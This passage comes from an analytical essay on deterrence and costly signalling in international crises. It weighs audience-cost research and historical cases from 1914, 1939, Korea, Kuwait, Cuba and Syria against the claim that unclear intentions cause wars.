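Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's sunk and tied-hands costs. Instalment costs, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, fall due in the future whether or not the state carries out its threat. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the state can recover them if it carries out the threat. When a government announces a new base, it has not yet spent anything, and its rival has to guess whether it will keep funding the base. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low, while the other three types did so only when they were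 high.

### When plain talk is enough

Diplomats spend much of their time making statements that involve no risk or sacrifice, which suggests that others sometimes learn from them. Fearon allows for this in a note, saying that his result changes if states meet often enough, in similar enough disputes, to build reputations.

*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarises Anne Sartori's 2002 argument that states need to keep a reputation for honest bargaining, and that this need makes their threats more believable. Suppose a defender that won't fight for an island this year expects a dispute next year over something it would fight for. If its rival believes its threat then, the defender avoids a war, which is worth 5 to it. Bluffing over the island gains it 3 if the bluff works, but if the challenger calls the bluff, nobody will believe the defender next year. If challengers call half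 of all bluffs, bluffing gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average and loses 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the defender does better to admit that it won't fight for the island. Bluffing is the better choice if challengers call fewer than 37.5% of bluffs.

A state's honesty about when it will use force therefore depends on whether it expects later disputes in which its reputation will matter, and on whether its rivals will remember what it did. It also depends on rivals sometimes testing each other's threats, which is dangerous when the defender is telling the truth. A state has much less reason to protect its reputation in a crisis it might not survive.

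A threat can also be risky because it may turn the other state into a better-prepared enemy. Robert Trager, who developed this argument in 2010, points out that a threatened state can strike first, realign its alliances or drain its adversary's resources. A government that would never fight has less to gain from taking this risk, so a threat made privately through ambassadors can be informative even if voters never hear of it. Shuhei Kurizaki adds that states sometimes keep threats private to avoid stirring up public feeling in the country they are threatening.

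The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk alone can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer together. Two states that would each attack only if they expected the other to attack should be able to reassure each other fairly easily. Talk can also work in a limited way between enemies. Suppose a challenger is bent on seizing one of two islands, doesn't care which, and would rather avoid a fight. A defender that would fight for the northern island but not the southern one has good reason to say so truthfully, because a lie would send the challenger to the island it values. The challenger then takes the southern island without a war. The defender could not have talked the challenger out of seizing either island, because any defender would like to claim that it would fight for both.

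### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

The most studied penalty for backing down is the anger of a leader's own public. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which leaders can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. These penalties, called audience costs, grow as the public confrontation goes on, so leaders gradually learn what their opponents really want. In the model, the side whose public would punish it more is always less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

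This theory needs at least two things to be true. Publics have to punish empty threats, and foreign governments have to expect them to.

Michael Tomz tested the first of these in 2007 with survey experiments. Americans read about an invented foreign crisis in which the president either stayed out from the beginning or threatened to use force and then backed down. Tomz randomly assigned the versions, along with details such as the other country's military strength and motives, so that he could attribute any difference in approval to the president's behaviour. Respondents approved less of the president who had made the empty threat.

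That comparison mixes two kinds of disapproval, as Kertzer and Brutger showed in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016). People may dislike a leader for saying one thing and doing another, or for threatening force in the first place. Separating the two requires a third group that reads about a leader who threatens and then fights. The gap in approval between this leader and the one who backs down measures how much people dislike inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger call the disapproval of the threat itself a belligerence cost. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency will hurt their country's reputation, while doves tend to worry that belligerence will.

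The distinction matters for deterrence because a leader incurs the belligerence cost as soon as he makes the threat. He can't avoid it by fighting, so it gives him no added reason to carry out the threat, though it might discourage a casual bluff. The simple comparison between staying out and backing down therefore overstates how strongly a public threat commits a leader to act.

The basic finding has held up well outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the audience-cost experiment, run in early 2023 in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The survey as a whole had about 3,000 attentive participants per country. Approval fell by a statistically significant amount in all seven countries, from 0.29 points on the approval scale in India to 0.91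 in Germany. The average drop was 0.66 points, about half the 1.36 points in the original American study. The effect is real, at least among people reading short stories about invented crises, but it is probably smaller than the early estimates suggested.

Leaders who back down from a declared threat may also escape punishment at home more easily than audience-cost theory supposes. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes experiments by William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis in which people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how well he managed the nation's reputation. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz have argued that leaders can justify backing down to their audiences. An adversary can expect a leader to use such a justification, for example that circumstances have changed.

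Promises to stay out of a war seem to bind leaders even less. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) describes a 2021 repeat of an earlier experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues. Participants punished a leader who backed out of a military commitment, but did not reduce their support for one who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. If real publics behave the same way, an adversary should be wary of assuming it can safely attack a place merely because a leader has said he won't defend it.

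Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises have mostly found little evidence of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that there was no evidence of them in any crisis since 1945. In their view, leaders rarely make unambiguous threats, and voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen great-power crises in 2012 and found little sign that audience costs had decided the outcome of any of them. Both studies cover the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on television. Fearon had used that speech to motivate his theory. But the historical record suggests that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little thought to the political damage Kennedy would suffer at home if he backed down.

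Defenders of the theory reply that large audience costs would be nearly invisible. Leaders who expect voters to remove them for an empty threat will avoid making one, so historians will find almost no cases of such punishment. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around this problem by estimating each country's audience costs from a model of how its disputes unfolded over time. They found that a country becomes more willing to start disputes when its own audience costs rise, because it expects its opponent to back down. They also found that larger audience costs lead to more peace overall.

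The reply is fair about punished leaders, but it fits the case of Khrushchev less well. Audience costs can deter only an adversary that notices them. Adversaries who notice them may back down before a crisis begins, so the crises historians study would involve those who don't notice. An experiment can avoid this problem by asking people on the receiving end of a threat.

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an experiment conducted with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Participants read that a fictional country objected to an American military base in a neighbouring state. Versions differed in whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship and in whether its leader threatened to remove the base by force. They first judged how likely an attack was if the base stayed and then learned that the leader had not attacked.

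A threat raised the share of participants who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points for the democracy and 23.7 points for the dictatorship. Compared with making no threat, an empty threat lowered the share who thought the leader's own people approved of him by 28.6 points. Neither effect differed significantly between the two kinds of government, which counts against Fearon's expectation that democracies have an advantage. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser had already concluded in 2012 that the existing data could not show whether democracies made more effective threats.

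The participants were members of the public, and ministers might judge differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. The members thought a state was more resolved when it tied its hands or sank costs, but how credible they found a signal depended heavily on their own views about foreign policy. The same declaration may therefore persuade some foreign ministers but not others.

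Publics seem to punish empty threats modestly, and outsiders can see this. It is much less clear whether the punishment is ever large enough to make a reluctant leader fight. In the island game, the penalty for yielding would have to exceed 2, and few leaders would choose a major war to avoid a dip in the polls.

A smaller penalty might still help a determined defender. Suppose there are no desperate challengers and the penalty is only 1, so that a bluffer yields when challenged and gets −4. In equilibrium, 44% of reluctant defenders bluff, which makes the challenger indifferent between challenging and backing off, and it challenges 75% of declarations. At that rate, a bluffer expects 0.75 × (−4) = −3, the same as it would get from silence. The risk of war falls from 10% to 7.5% because challengers leave a quarter of the determined defenders alone. This assumes the challenger takes careful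 account of a small penalty, which participants in Quek's experiments generally did not do.

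## Whether unclear intentions caused the two world wars

In 1914 Britain had friendly agreements with France and Russia, but no alliance obliged it to fight for either. For most of the final crisis its Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, declined to say what Britain would do. In 1939 the British government announced that it would fight for Poland five months before the war began. If Yudkowsky is right that both world wars began because intentions were unclear, then each time German leaders must have misjudged Britain, the British must have been able to speak more plainly, and the Germans must have been willing to hold back once they believed them.

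### What Grey told the Germans

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. The Austrian government decided to use the murder as an occasion for war with Serbia. On 5 and 6 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria whatever it did, which historians call the blank cheque. An attack on Serbia might bring in Russia, and then Russia's ally France. Germany's only plan for such a war, the Schlieffen Plan, began with an invasion of France through neutral Belgium. So a quarrel over Serbia could force the British to decide whether they would fight for France.

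The Austrians and Germans hid their intentions until 23 July, when Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum designed to be unacceptable. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, points out that Grey had already warned the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, on 9 July that Britain would in no case side with the aggressor in a continental war. But German leaders meant to make Russia look like the aggressor, so they could have found the warning rather encouraging.

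The day after the ultimatum, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, began asking Britain to declare its solidarity with Russia and France. He and the French ambassador pressed the British ambassador in St Petersburg on this almost daily, according to Young's *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis*. Grey replied that the British public would not approve of a war over Serbia and proposed talks between Britain, Germany, France and Italy instead.

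Britain sent conflicting signals. The navy kept its main fleets together after a trial mobilisation, and on 27 July Grey told the Russian ambassador that this ought to correct any impression that Britain would stand aside. But the day before, King George V had talked for six minutes with Wilhelm's brother, Prince Heinrich. Nobody knows exactly what the King said, but Wilhelm took it as a promise of neutrality.

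Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July. When the British Cabinet met the next day, only Grey and Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, favoured intervention. One minister, John Burns, said that they "decided not to decide". Grey then warned Lichnowsky not to assume from the friendly tone of their conversations that Britain would stay out. He also told the French and Russians that Britain had no obligation to intervene. The German government heard only the warning and did not know that the Cabinet was divided.

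The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* records that on 30 July Britain also rejected a German offer to take no French territory in Europe in return for British neutrality, and refused to promise the French ambassador that it would fight. On 31 July Grey told Lichnowsky that if Germany made a reasonable peace proposal and Russia and France turned it down, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Otherwise, he said, "if France became involved we should be drawn in." This was his plainest warning during the crisis, and the history reprints the telegram in which he reported it. That night the German ambassador in St Petersburg gave Russia until noon to halt its mobilisation.

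On 1 August Lichnowsky misread a conversation with Grey and reported that Britain might stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm called for champagne, and he and his advisers tried to change the war plan so that the army would march only against Russia. They soon learned of the mistake. Germany declared war on Russia the same day, and German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, the day the British Cabinet finally reached a firm decision. Grey put the case to the House of Commons on 3 August, saying that Britain would suffer terribly "whether we are in it or whether we stand aside." Germany invaded Belgium the next morning, and Britain declared war that night.

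### The case that a plain warning would have worked

Many people who knew Grey thought he could have prevented the First World War. On 25 July 1914 Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote that the Germans might still hesitate if they came to expect Britain to side with France and Russia. Lord Lansdowne, Grey's predecessor, said after the war that "a perfectly explicit statement" might have avoided it. David Lloyd George, the wartime prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that events would have gone differently if Grey had told Germany in time at what point Britain would fight. Otte (2015), one of Grey's defenders, writes in *The Long Shadow of War* that Grey's critics still "dominate the field".

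The evidence from these witnesses is weaker than it looks. Mombauer notes that Crowe had changed his mind by 31 July, and that Lansdowne conceded Grey could not have made such a statement without the Cabinet's support. Lloyd George was in that Cabinet, and on 29 July he was not one of the two ministers who wanted to intervene.

A crisis eighteen months earlier provides better evidence. The historian John Röhl describes it in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a discussion between three historians and the political scientist Jack Levy. In November 1912 Serbia was demanding a corridor to the Adriatic Sea and Austria was threatening to attack it. Germany had promised to back Austria, and Bethmann said so in the German parliament on 2 December. The next day Lord Haldane, speaking for Grey, told Lichnowsky that Britain could "under no circumstances tolerate the crushing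 of the French". Wilhelm called his generals and admirals together on 8 December. Röhl argues that they decided to withdraw the support promised to Austria because they now realised that Britain would fight, and that this decision dissuaded the Austrians from attacking.

Thomas Otte doubts that the meeting mattered so much. Bethmann was not there, dismissed it as the emperor "playing war again", and made no systematic preparations for war afterward. Röhl replies that historians have underrated the meeting partly because of a doctored source. In the published diary of Admiral von Müller, who attended, the account of the meeting ends with the remark that the result "amounted to almost nothing". The editor had cut the next lines, in which Müller complained that the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted war "the sooner the better" but had not proposed an ultimatum that would start one. The navy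 wanted to delay war for another year and a half so that it could widen a canal for its largest battleships.

If Röhl is right, the episode supports the argument for declarations better than any other from this period. Germany misjudged Britain, heard a plain statement before anyone had moved, believed it and held back. But the restraint did not last. The same meeting led to a larger German army, France and Russia expanded theirs in response, and by 1914 Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40% before 1917. German leaders concluded that they would soon be unable to win a war on two fronts. Trager's warning that a threat can create a better-prepared enemy seems to apply here. The British statement of 1912 may have prevented one war but also helped to start the arms race that later made German generals want to fight.

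Levy finds a second sign that British intentions mattered. In his account, Bethmann wanted a local war between Austria and Serbia, could tolerate a continental war against Russia and France, and regarded a war that included Britain as the worst outcome. Lichnowsky's report of Grey's warning reached Bethmann on the evening of 29 July. He immediately sent a series of telegrams urging the Austrians to occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and stop there, and hinted that Germany might abandon them. He had also just learned of a Russian mobilisation order, so Grey's warning may not have been the only reason for the telegrams, but it was probably a large part of it. The warning came more than three weeks after Bethmann had promised Austria his support, when the Austrians were already at war and Moltke was urging them on.

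### Did the Germans need telling?

Mombauer argues that Grey's critics and defenders both exaggerate his importance. British ministers had made their position fairly clear during earlier crises, and Lichnowsky kept repeating it to Berlin. He later wrote, in *Prince Lichnowsky's Reply to Sir Edward Grey*, that he had "invariably reported" that Germany would have to reckon with British opposition in a war against France. In February 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told him to be more optimistic, because Germany had not built its fleet for nothing. Mombauer thinks German leaders hoped for British neutrality because it would make victory easier, but their decision did not depend on it.

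Mombauer says both that German leaders did not believe the British warnings and that they took the one of 29 July at face value. The two claims are compatible if the Germans changed their minds that evening. But then they had made their earlier decisions, including the blank cheque, while still hoping that Britain would stay out, and a more convincing statement might have removed that hope in time. In an overview for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Mombauer writes that Chancellor Bethmann tried to restrain Austria only once it was clear that Britain would become involved, and that he acted too late and too feebly. Her stronger claim that Grey's attitude made not "the slightest difference" to German resolve is therefore hard to accept, because it made some difference to Bethmann, at least for a day or so.

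Bethmann's expectations before then are uncertain. In March 1914 he guessed that Britain would "probably initially remain neutral" and would step in if France were defeated. Levy suspects that he and Wilhelm still thought this in July. They knew that Britain would not let Germany crush France, but they expected British help to come too late to stop the initial German advance. If so, they lacked a statement of when Britain would act. Grey had told his ambassador in Berlin in 1912 that Britain "might not be able to sit still" if Germany tried to crush France, which left the timing open. Otte, however, cites a conversation four days before the assassination in which Bethmann seemed to expect Britain to fight if Germany attacked France or Belgium.

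Some Germans also thought that what Britain did hardly mattered. In 1911 Wilhelm had asked what use it would be for the British to land their 50,000 men in a war between armies of millions. Moltke expected Britain to join in, and criticised those who thought otherwise, yet he still wanted war. He would have learned nothing new from a clearer statement that Britain would fight, and such a statement would not have made the British army any larger.

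Scholars can therefore agree about what the Germans believed and still disagree about what the Germans would have done, because that decision also depended on what the Germans expected to happen if they kept the peace. Suppose two German leaders value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Leader content with peace | Leader who fears Russia's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Austria defeats Serbia and Russia stays out | +4 | +4 |
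| War against Russia and France | +2 | +2 |
| War against Russia, France and Britain | −10 | −10 |
| Germany restrains Austria | 0 | −5 |

Both leaders think there is a 50% chance that Russia will stay out. If b is the chance that Britain joins a wider war, backing Austria is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2(1 − b) − 10b) = 3 − 6b to each of them. The first leader will back Austria if he thinks b is below 50% and restrain it otherwise, so a convincing British declaration would change his decision. The second expects a worse war or a humiliating decline within a few years, so he values peace at −5. He would back Austria even if he were certain that Britain would fight, because that is worth −3 to him. The numbers are invented, but Bethmann behaved more like the first leader on the night of 29 July, and Moltke more like the second. Moltke's position is close to Fearon's case of a declining state that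 attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

For a few hours on 1 August 1914, the Germans mistakenly believed that Britain would stay neutral. They valued British neutrality enough to try to rearrange their entire deployment, but they still intended to fight Russia. At that late stage, British intentions affected where the German army would go more than whether it would go to war.

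### A government that had not made up its mind

Grey could not have revealed British intentions, as his critics say he should have, because the Cabinet had not agreed on any. On 31 July Crowe sent him an emotional private memorandum, convinced that the government was about to ruin the country's reputation. The introduction to Gooch and Temperley's *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (1926) reports that Grey substantially agreed with the memorandum but could not act on it, because the Cabinet and the country were so divided. If he had promised in mid-July to fight for France, he would have been bluffing, and his colleagues might well have disowned him. They united only when Belgium was threatened. Grey also feared that a promise of support would make France and Russia readier to risk war.

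Young quotes several historians on whether Grey should at least have sounded more threatening. Luigi Albertini and Sean McMeekin think he should have followed Buchanan's suggestion of 24 July and warned Germany that Britain would find it difficult to stay neutral in a general war. Otte believes Grey thought friendly advice was more likely than threats to make the Germans restrain Austria. The warning Buchanan suggested would have been honest, since it was a forecast rather than a pledge, but it would have resembled the earlier statements that Jagow had dismissed.

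Britain would have needed a different policy well before the crisis to make a firm pledge, probably a formal alliance with France and Russia. Sazonov had argued for something like this early in 1914 because he thought Germany would never take the risk if it knew beforehand that Britain would fight. Zara Steiner and Keith Neilson, whom Mombauer quotes, call it "debatable" whether a British commitment would have prevented the war. That seems right. A commitment made before 5 July would have given Bethmann and Wilhelm a strong reason to hold Austria back, and Levy thinks Austria would not have attacked without German support. But the generals would still have argued that Germany should fight before 1917, and an alliance encircling Germany would have given them another argument.

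### The guarantee to Poland

In 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, stated clearly in advance when Britain would act, as Grey's critics had wanted Grey to do. On 31 March, about two weeks after German troops had occupied Prague, he told the House of Commons that if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and the Polish government considered it vital to resist by force, the British government would feel bound "at once" to give Poland "all support in their power". He added that France took the same position. The government reprinted the statement in *The British War Blue Book*, a collection of diplomatic documents.

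Chamberlain was less exact about the trigger. He spoke of Poland's independence and left the Poles to judge when it was in danger. He did not mention Danzig, a mainly German, self-governing city on the Baltic that Hitler wanted to annex. On 6 April Britain and Poland agreed to make the promise permanent and mutual, and acknowledged that they still had to define more precisely when it would apply.

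Hitler responded quickly to the guarantee in a speech at Wilhelmshaven on 1 April, warning that anyone willing to pull chestnuts out of the fire for the great powers must expect to burn their fingers.

In August Germany and the Soviet Union announced that they would sign a non-aggression pact. Chamberlain heard that some people in Berlin thought they no longer had to reckon with Britain because of the pact. He wrote to Hitler on 22 August that "no greater mistake could be made." The letter appears in *Developments Leading Immediately to the Outbreak of Hostilities*, another part of the same collection. Chamberlain recalled the allegation that a clearer British position in 1914 would have avoided the catastrophe. He did not say whether he agreed, but he promised that this time there would be "no such tragic misunderstanding."

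The British ambassador, Sir Nevile Henderson, delivered the letter at Hitler's mountain residence the next day. At their first meeting, Hitler was furious and told him that Germany had nothing to lose and Britain had a lot to lose. At the second, he was calm and said that he was fifty and would rather have the war now than at fifty-five or sixty. In his written reply, he acknowledged the British statement but said it could "make no change" in his determination. He also agreed with Chamberlain that the war would be long.

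Even so, Hitler hesitated. He had ordered his army to attack Poland at dawn on 26 August. On the 25th Britain and Poland signed their treaty of mutual assistance, and that evening he called off the attack. He spent the next few days trying to separate Britain from Poland, then invaded on 1 September. Britain and France declared war two days later.

### Why Hitler attacked anyway

Hitler may not have believed that Chamberlain would fight. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France had let him take the border regions of Czechoslovakia rather than go to war, and they did not fight when he occupied Prague the following March. According to notes of a meeting on 22 August 1939, he told his generals that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, remembered him sitting in silence when the British ultimatum arrived on 3 September and then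 asking his foreign minister what would happen now.

The postponement fits this explanation. The treaty of 25 August repeated the main promise Chamberlain had made in March, so anyone who already believed him would have learned little from it. It would have been more informative to someone who suspected a bluff, because Britain signed it even after the Soviet pact had made the promise more dangerous to keep. But Mussolini told Hitler the same day that Italy was not ready for war, and it is impossible to say how much each piece of news contributed.

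Hitler's letter of 23 August is poor evidence that he believed the British and didn't care, though it reads that way. He would have had good reason to write the same thing if he had thought Chamberlain was bluffing. Henderson suspected that one passage, in which Hitler threatened to mobilise, was partly meant to show that Germany could not be intimidated.

Hitler could also have fully believed Chamberlain's warning and still expected to conquer Poland. Britain had no means of sending an army there, and the French made only a small attack on Germany's western border. The Soviet Union could have helped, but its pact with Germany ruled that out. Chamberlain came close to admitting the problem when he warned Hitler not to expect an early end to the war even after a success on one front. He was threatening to punish Germany through a long war, but could do little to stop it from taking Poland.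 Organised Polish resistance ended in early October, before British forces had done any serious fighting on land.

Finally, Hitler may have been willing to accept a war with Britain. He told Henderson that he did not want one but would not shrink from it, and his remark about his age suggests that he thought time was against him. This is probably the most important explanation, because it is the only one that accounts for what he did after 25 August. By then he had seen the treaty and knew there was a serious risk of war with Britain and France, but he waited six days and then took that risk. His doubts about British resolve and his confidence that nobody could save Poland would have made that decision easier.

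### What follows for premises 1 to 3

The outbreak of war in 1939 is a problem for the argument whether or not Hitler believed Britain would fight. If he thought Chamberlain was bluffing, an explicit declaration made five months before the war and repeated in writing failed to correct his misjudgement, which counts against premise 2. If he believed Chamberlain and attacked anyway, the case counts against premise 3. Premise 1 might still be true, since Hitler may well have misjudged Britain, but not because the British had been unclear.

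A defender of the argument could reply that the declaration came too late, and that Britain should have warned Hitler in 1938 or earlier, before he had learned to expect concessions. But at the time of Munich, Chamberlain was unwilling to go to war over the Czech border regions. If he had stated his intentions candidly that autumn, Hitler would have learned that he could have them. Britain would have needed to become willing to fight before a clearer statement of its intentions could help deter him.

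The war of 1914 gives premise 1 more support, because the leaders who issued the blank cheque probably underestimated the chance that Britain would fight from the start, though Moltke did not. The July crisis did not properly test premise 2, because no British minister could make an explicit declaration before the fighting began. The crisis of December 1912 supports both premise 2 and premise 3, if Röhl has read it correctly. Bethmann's change of course on 29 July supports premise 3 for him, but not for the generals around him.

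Yudkowsky's claim is therefore partly right about 1914 and mostly wrong about 1939. Truman's version is more accurate, because he wanted potential attackers to see overwhelming force as well as clear intentions. In both years, German leaders had reason to think they could win the opening campaign before Britain could do much to stop them, and a plainer statement from London would not have changed that.

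## What later crises and alliance data show

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. American officials had recently said in each case that the United States had no obligation to defend the victim, but it went to war both times. Critics blamed Secretary of State Dean Acheson for the first invasion and April Glaspie, the ambassador in Baghdad, for the second. If the critics are right, these wars are better evidence for early declarations than either world war. Historians can now check their claim against Soviet and Iraqi documents.

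### Korea: a policy that changed after the attack

On 12 January 1950 Acheson told the National Press Club that the American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific ran through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines. He said nobody could guarantee the places beyond it, which included South Korea, so their people would have to resist an attack themselves and then turn to the United Nations. In his 1952 presidential campaign, Eisenhower blamed the speech for the Korean War.

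Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, found only one released Soviet document in which communist leaders discuss the speech. In it, two senior Soviet officials and the Chinese leader Mao Zedong complain about Acheson's remarks on China and do not mention Korea. North Korean leader Kim Il Sung apparently thought Acheson had put South Korea inside the US defensive perimeter. However, a former Soviet official told historians that Stalin studied the speech carefully and that it influenced him.

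Stalin's talks with Kim are better evidence. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby 2002) quotes the Soviet record of a meeting in March 1949, when Stalin refused to let Kim invade. He said the North's army was not strong enough, American troops were still in the South and would interfere, and an attack would break the Soviet-American agreement dividing Korea at the 38th parallel. The American troops left that June. Stalin turned down a smaller attack in September, but by April 1950 he had changed his mind. He told Kim that the Americans had not dared to fight for China, that the Soviet Union now had a Chinese alliance and an atomic bomb, and that according to information from the United States "the prevailing mood is not to interfere."

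Weathersby infers that this information was NSC-48, a secret American policy paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the perimeter, and that Stalin could have obtained it through a British spy. If so, he had read American policy correctly, and President Truman changed the policy within days of the invasion. Stalin would have learned much the same thing from a candid declaration in January as he did from Acheson's speech, and having read the secret paper, he would have recognized a tougher declaration as a bluff. Unlike the British Cabinet in July 1914, the Truman administration had agreed on a policy, but it did not foresee how it would react when somebody tested that policy.

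Stalin still worried that the Americans might fight. He told Kim that the war had to be over before they could "come to their senses", refused to promise Soviet troops, and made his approval depend on Mao's. Kim expected to win in three days. Matray concludes that Acheson's speech had no perceptible effect and that Stalin acted mainly because he feared a later attack from the South. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is harder to reconcile with the reasons Stalin gave in April, most of which describe an opportunity. He seems to have thought American intervention fairly unlikely and planned a quick war to make it even less likely. Keeping American troops in South Korea might well have deterred him, and would have been much more persuasive than words alone, since he had named the troops as an obstacle in 1949.

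### Kuwait: a ruler who expected a plot

In July 1990 Iraq massed troops on its border with Kuwait, which it accused of stealing Iraqi oil and pumping more than its agreed quota. On 24 July a State Department spokeswoman said that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait and "no special defense or security commitments" to it, according to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991). The next day the US ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his dispute with Kuwait. She later testified that she had also warned him that the United States would defend its vital interests and support its friends in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*.

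Glaspie's remark repeated what American officials had told Iraqi diplomats at least three times in the previous week, according to Chardell (2023) in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*. The records he draws on, which American forces captured in 2003, show that Saddam believed the United States, Israel and Kuwait were conspiring against him. He thought the decline of the Soviet Union had left America unchecked for about five years, that Israel was preparing to bomb Iraq, and that Kuwait was driving down the oil price to weaken Iraq first.

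Brands (2012), in *Conspiring Bastards*, also used the captured records and concluded that historians need to revise the idea that Washington gave Saddam a "green light". The historian Ibrahim Al-Marashi agrees in his review of the published version, which Hal Brands wrote with David Palkki. Saddam was too suspicious of the Americans to have trusted a hint that he could invade safely, and he probably met Glaspie to find out how they would react.

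Saddam's suspicion makes it doubtful that a firm warning would have worked either. He might have believed it and taken it as further proof of the plot. He had already read joint exercises between American and Kuwaiti forces in 1989 that way, and his government's newspaper presented a meeting between Glaspie and the Kuwaiti ambassador as proof that the United States and Kuwait were working together. Iraq also had one plan to seize two islands and a strip of territory no more than 50 kilometres deep, and another to take the whole country. According to Chardell, the smaller plan was more likely until late July, when Saddam decided that holding all of Kuwait would help him deter the United States and Israel. A stronger American warning might therefore have made him more likely to choose the larger plan.

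It remains unclear what Saddam expected the Americans to do. The historian Brandon Wolfe-Hunnicutt, reviewing another study based on the captured records, complains that it offers no evidence on this point. He suggests that Saddam may not have known what they would do because the US government did not know either. In a talk summarised in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the Iraq specialist Amatzia Baram said Saddam was confident that his army could fight the Americans to a standstill and that they would leave early to avoid casualties. If Baram is right, a promise to fight would not have been enough to deter Saddam, because he misjudged how the fighting would go.

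### Cuba: a warning three months late

President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union in public before he knew that it was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 4 September 1962 the White House said that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive weapons appeared there. Nine days later Kennedy promised to do "whatever must be done" to protect American security. Coleman quotes both statements in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. But Soviet leaders had first seen the plan to send the missiles on 24 May and had approved it on 10 June, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). Kennedy's first warning came almost three months after that approval, though the missiles were not yet ready.

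To heed the warnings in September, Khrushchev would have had to cancel a large operation already under way and disappoint his Cuban ally. Instead, on 7 September, three days after the first warning, he enlarged the operation by adding twelve short-range rocket launchers with nuclear warheads and six nuclear bombs for aircraft. The dates suggest, but do not prove, that he now thought an American invasion more likely and wanted to be able to repel it. American intelligence never found the warheads. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would very likely have used these weapons at once against an American landing.

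Kennedy's warnings deterred no one, but they constrained his own government. On 16 October, the day he saw photographs of the missiles, one of his advisers proposed telling Khrushchev that a limited air strike merely fulfilled "the statements we've made all along". The president's brother Robert pointed out that the missiles had come "after the warning". Both remarks are in the transcript published by the JFK Library. Kennedy doubted that the missiles added much to Soviet strength, and he said that evening that perhaps he should have announced in September that he didn't care about them. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would now be dangerous.

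Kennedy had not planned how to respond either. One of his advisers later recalled, in an article for the Arms Control Association, that nobody had debated this in advance because Soviet officials had assured Washington there would be no missiles. The administration had warned against a step it did not expect Khrushchev to take. The crisis ended without war when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

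Kennedy could hardly have issued a warning in May, because he did not yet suspect anything. Secret projects generally pose this problem, since a timely warning has to cover something the state issuing it has not yet thought of. An earlier warning might not have helped anyway, since Khrushchev's great efforts to hide the missiles suggest that he already expected Washington to object.

### Syria and Ukraine: a line not enforced and a promise kept

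President Barack Obama warned Syria early enough, but he did not say how he would respond. On 20 August 2012, answering a reporter's question, he said that if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" were moved or used, that would cross a "red line" and change his calculus. The Syrian government apparently used small amounts of the nerve agent sarin the following spring, and the White House responded in June by promising the rebels more help. On 21 August 2013, a much larger sarin attack on Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count.

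Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first seek approval from Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. The British parliament had already voted against taking part. In September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama put the strike aside.

The red line failed as deterrence. It was a threat in the narrow sense, since Obama badly wanted to stay out of the Syrian war, and President Bashar al-Assad could see that. The phrase "a whole bunch" also gave Assad room to test the response with small attacks, much as Schelling warned when he described dividing an advance into small steps. The threat of a strike worked better as compellence. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals without a US strike, though it kept or rebuilt enough to use sarin again in 2017.

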